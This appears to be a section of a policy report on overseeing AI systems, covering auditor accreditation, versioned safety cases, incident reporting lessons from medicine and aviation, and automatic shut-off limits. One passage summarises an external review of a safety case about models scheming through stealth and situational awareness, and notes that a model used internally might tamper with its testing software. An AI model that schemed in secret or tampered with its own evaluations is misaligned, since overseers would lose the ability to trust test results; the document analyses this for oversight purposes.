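It is unclear who could do this work by 2028. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, note that standard training and accreditation for AI auditors are only beginning to develop. Their method examines how a company builds a system as well as the results. They tried it on a document-tagging tool and a housing-allocation tool, and the six experts they interviewed were positive. This is early evidence, and both tools are much simpler than a frontier model. Large accounting firms have long experience of independence rules but little of testing advanced AI. Groups such as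 METR have tested advanced AI but have little experience of independence rules, and they depend on developers for access.

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme, a waiting period for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US listed companies. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI or promote auditing, so they have an interest in demand for audits. The group does admit that auditors' dependence on income from the companies they audit is a problem, and calls for urgent work on other ways to pay them.

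The best evidence on that problem comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors. In a two-year experiment, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't isolate the effect of the payment. Random assignment would work less well in Illinois, where a handful of auditors would keep meeting the same few developers.

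### Keeping a safety case up to date

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough, as a versioned record that developers update after each test or change of design. To do this, they have to record what each piece of evidence depends on. For A's public assistant, part of the record might look like this:

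| Claim | Evidence | What makes the evidence out of date |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't plan a serious cyberattack | Tests of its skills with the filters off | New weights or tools, or more computing power per answer |
| The assistant refuses dangerous requests | Results on 1,000 fixed requests | New weights, system prompt or filter |
| Staff would notice a harmful change within a day | Exercises with planted faults | New monitoring software, or a large rise in traffic |
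| Staff can restore the previous version within an hour | A monthly drill | New server software, or deletion of the old version |

When an engineer edits the system prompt, software can look up which claims depend on it, mark the second claim as unsupported and rerun the 1,000 requests. The other claims are unaffected. Retraining the model would undermine the first two claims. A claim can also fail when A has changed nothing, for example if attackers invent a method that the 1,000 requests don't cover. Software that tracks only A's changes will miss this, so someone still has to read the new research.

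The paper divides the work among three tools. A builder helps the developer assemble the case and add new results, a validator helps a government body or accredited outsider check it, and a registry stores the approved versions so that overseers can trace what changed. Tracing changes this way works less well for a company like B, because if A updates the model without notice, the registry will show no change to B's software.

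*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined the safety case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that a model would need both great stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm in secret, and that tests showed Gemini lacked the necessary abilities. The reviewers found this evidence narrower than it looked, because nine of the 11 awareness tests checked essentially the same thing: whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task.

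They object more broadly that product testing alone can't justify deploying a system capable of severe harm. Test results for one version don't guarantee anything about the next unless the developer controls changes and retests. The testing software may have faults, and a model used inside the company might tamper with it. Managers may also weaken oversight under commercial pressure. Aviation, nuclear power and medical-device companies therefore have to show that their processes and organisations are sound, as well as their products.

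The reviewers also wanted the case to explain what would make it invalid. This gap matters because the case depends on Gemini lacking certain abilities, and DeepMind has a commercial reason to improve some of them, since they make a product more useful.

The review is limited because the reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and worked mainly from published documents, so the company may have process evidence they didn't see. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it only as research. Neither limit weakens their point about updates.

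The review took six people about one day a week for three months, or four person-months. By the time it came out in April 2026, Google had already released newer models. Outside reviewers working at this pace can judge how a developer handles changes, but they can't check every change before it reaches users.

### Evidence from other industries

The AI rules are too new to show whether they reduce harm, but medicine has monitored products after launch for much longer. RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, went on sale in the United States in 1998. In its trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed a dangerous bowel blockage, too few to rule out chance. After 15 reports from doctors revealed a pattern, health officials suspended the vaccine in July 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. The risk turned out to be roughly one in 10,000.

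The painkiller Vioxx stayed on sale for more than five years, until September 2004. Researchers later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Heart attacks are common, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to blame the drug, and it took a controlled trial to confirm the link. A biased hiring tool resembles Vioxx more than RotaShield, because rejections are common too. Incident reports are unlikely to reveal the bias, but B's repeated tests could.

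Under-reporting is severe even in medicine. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that, in the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. The RotaShield case shows that a reporting system can still work if the harm is unusual enough to stand out. Fear of punishment can also discourage reporting. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal cautions in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

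Aviation deals with that fear more directly. Since 1976, US pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them, and those who report promptly get some protection from penalties. Flying has become far safer since then, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, so it is hard to tell how much the reports contributed.

Good information also doesn't help if nobody acts on it. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the US aviation regulator estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The regulator let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and a second crash in March 2019 killed 157 people.

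The clearest evidence on the effect of a reporting law itself comes from cybersecurity. At different times, US states began requiring companies to tell people about data breaches. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared the states and found that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by a modest amount, about 6%. These laws warn victims directly so they can protect themselves, which is not the main purpose of any of the AI rules in the table.

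### Small firms and fast harms

Rerunning old applications costs B little, but a review like the one of DeepMind's safety case would cost about €40,000 at €10,000 per person-month. B couldn't pay for that after every update. Illinois avoids the problem by requiring audits only of large developers, but Articles 72 and 73 will apply to B whatever its size, and a firm with ten employees may struggle to investigate an incident in 15 days. It would help if B could send a short notice first and A had to answer B's questions within a few days.

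Some harms are over long before any reporting deadline, including one of 15 days. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

Only an automatic limit is fast enough for such cases. Knight could have capped the number of orders its software could send without a person's approval. B could set its tool to stop whenever it shortlists women at less than 0.9 times the rate for men. Because this ratio varies by chance, the limit would sometimes stop a sound tool. If the true rates are 30% for women and 31% for men, a check on 2,000 applicants, half of them women, would do so about one time in seven. A check on 10,000 applicants would do so less than one time in 100, but a real fault would affect five times as many people before the tool stopped.

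Limits and rollbacks can't undo some harms. Once thieves have copied a model's weights, the developer can't get the copy back, so a quick warning is useful mainly because it lets other people prepare. SB 53 requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft has led to death or injury, which is too late to warn the first victims. The EU Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches is better because it doesn't depend on someone using the stolen copy first.
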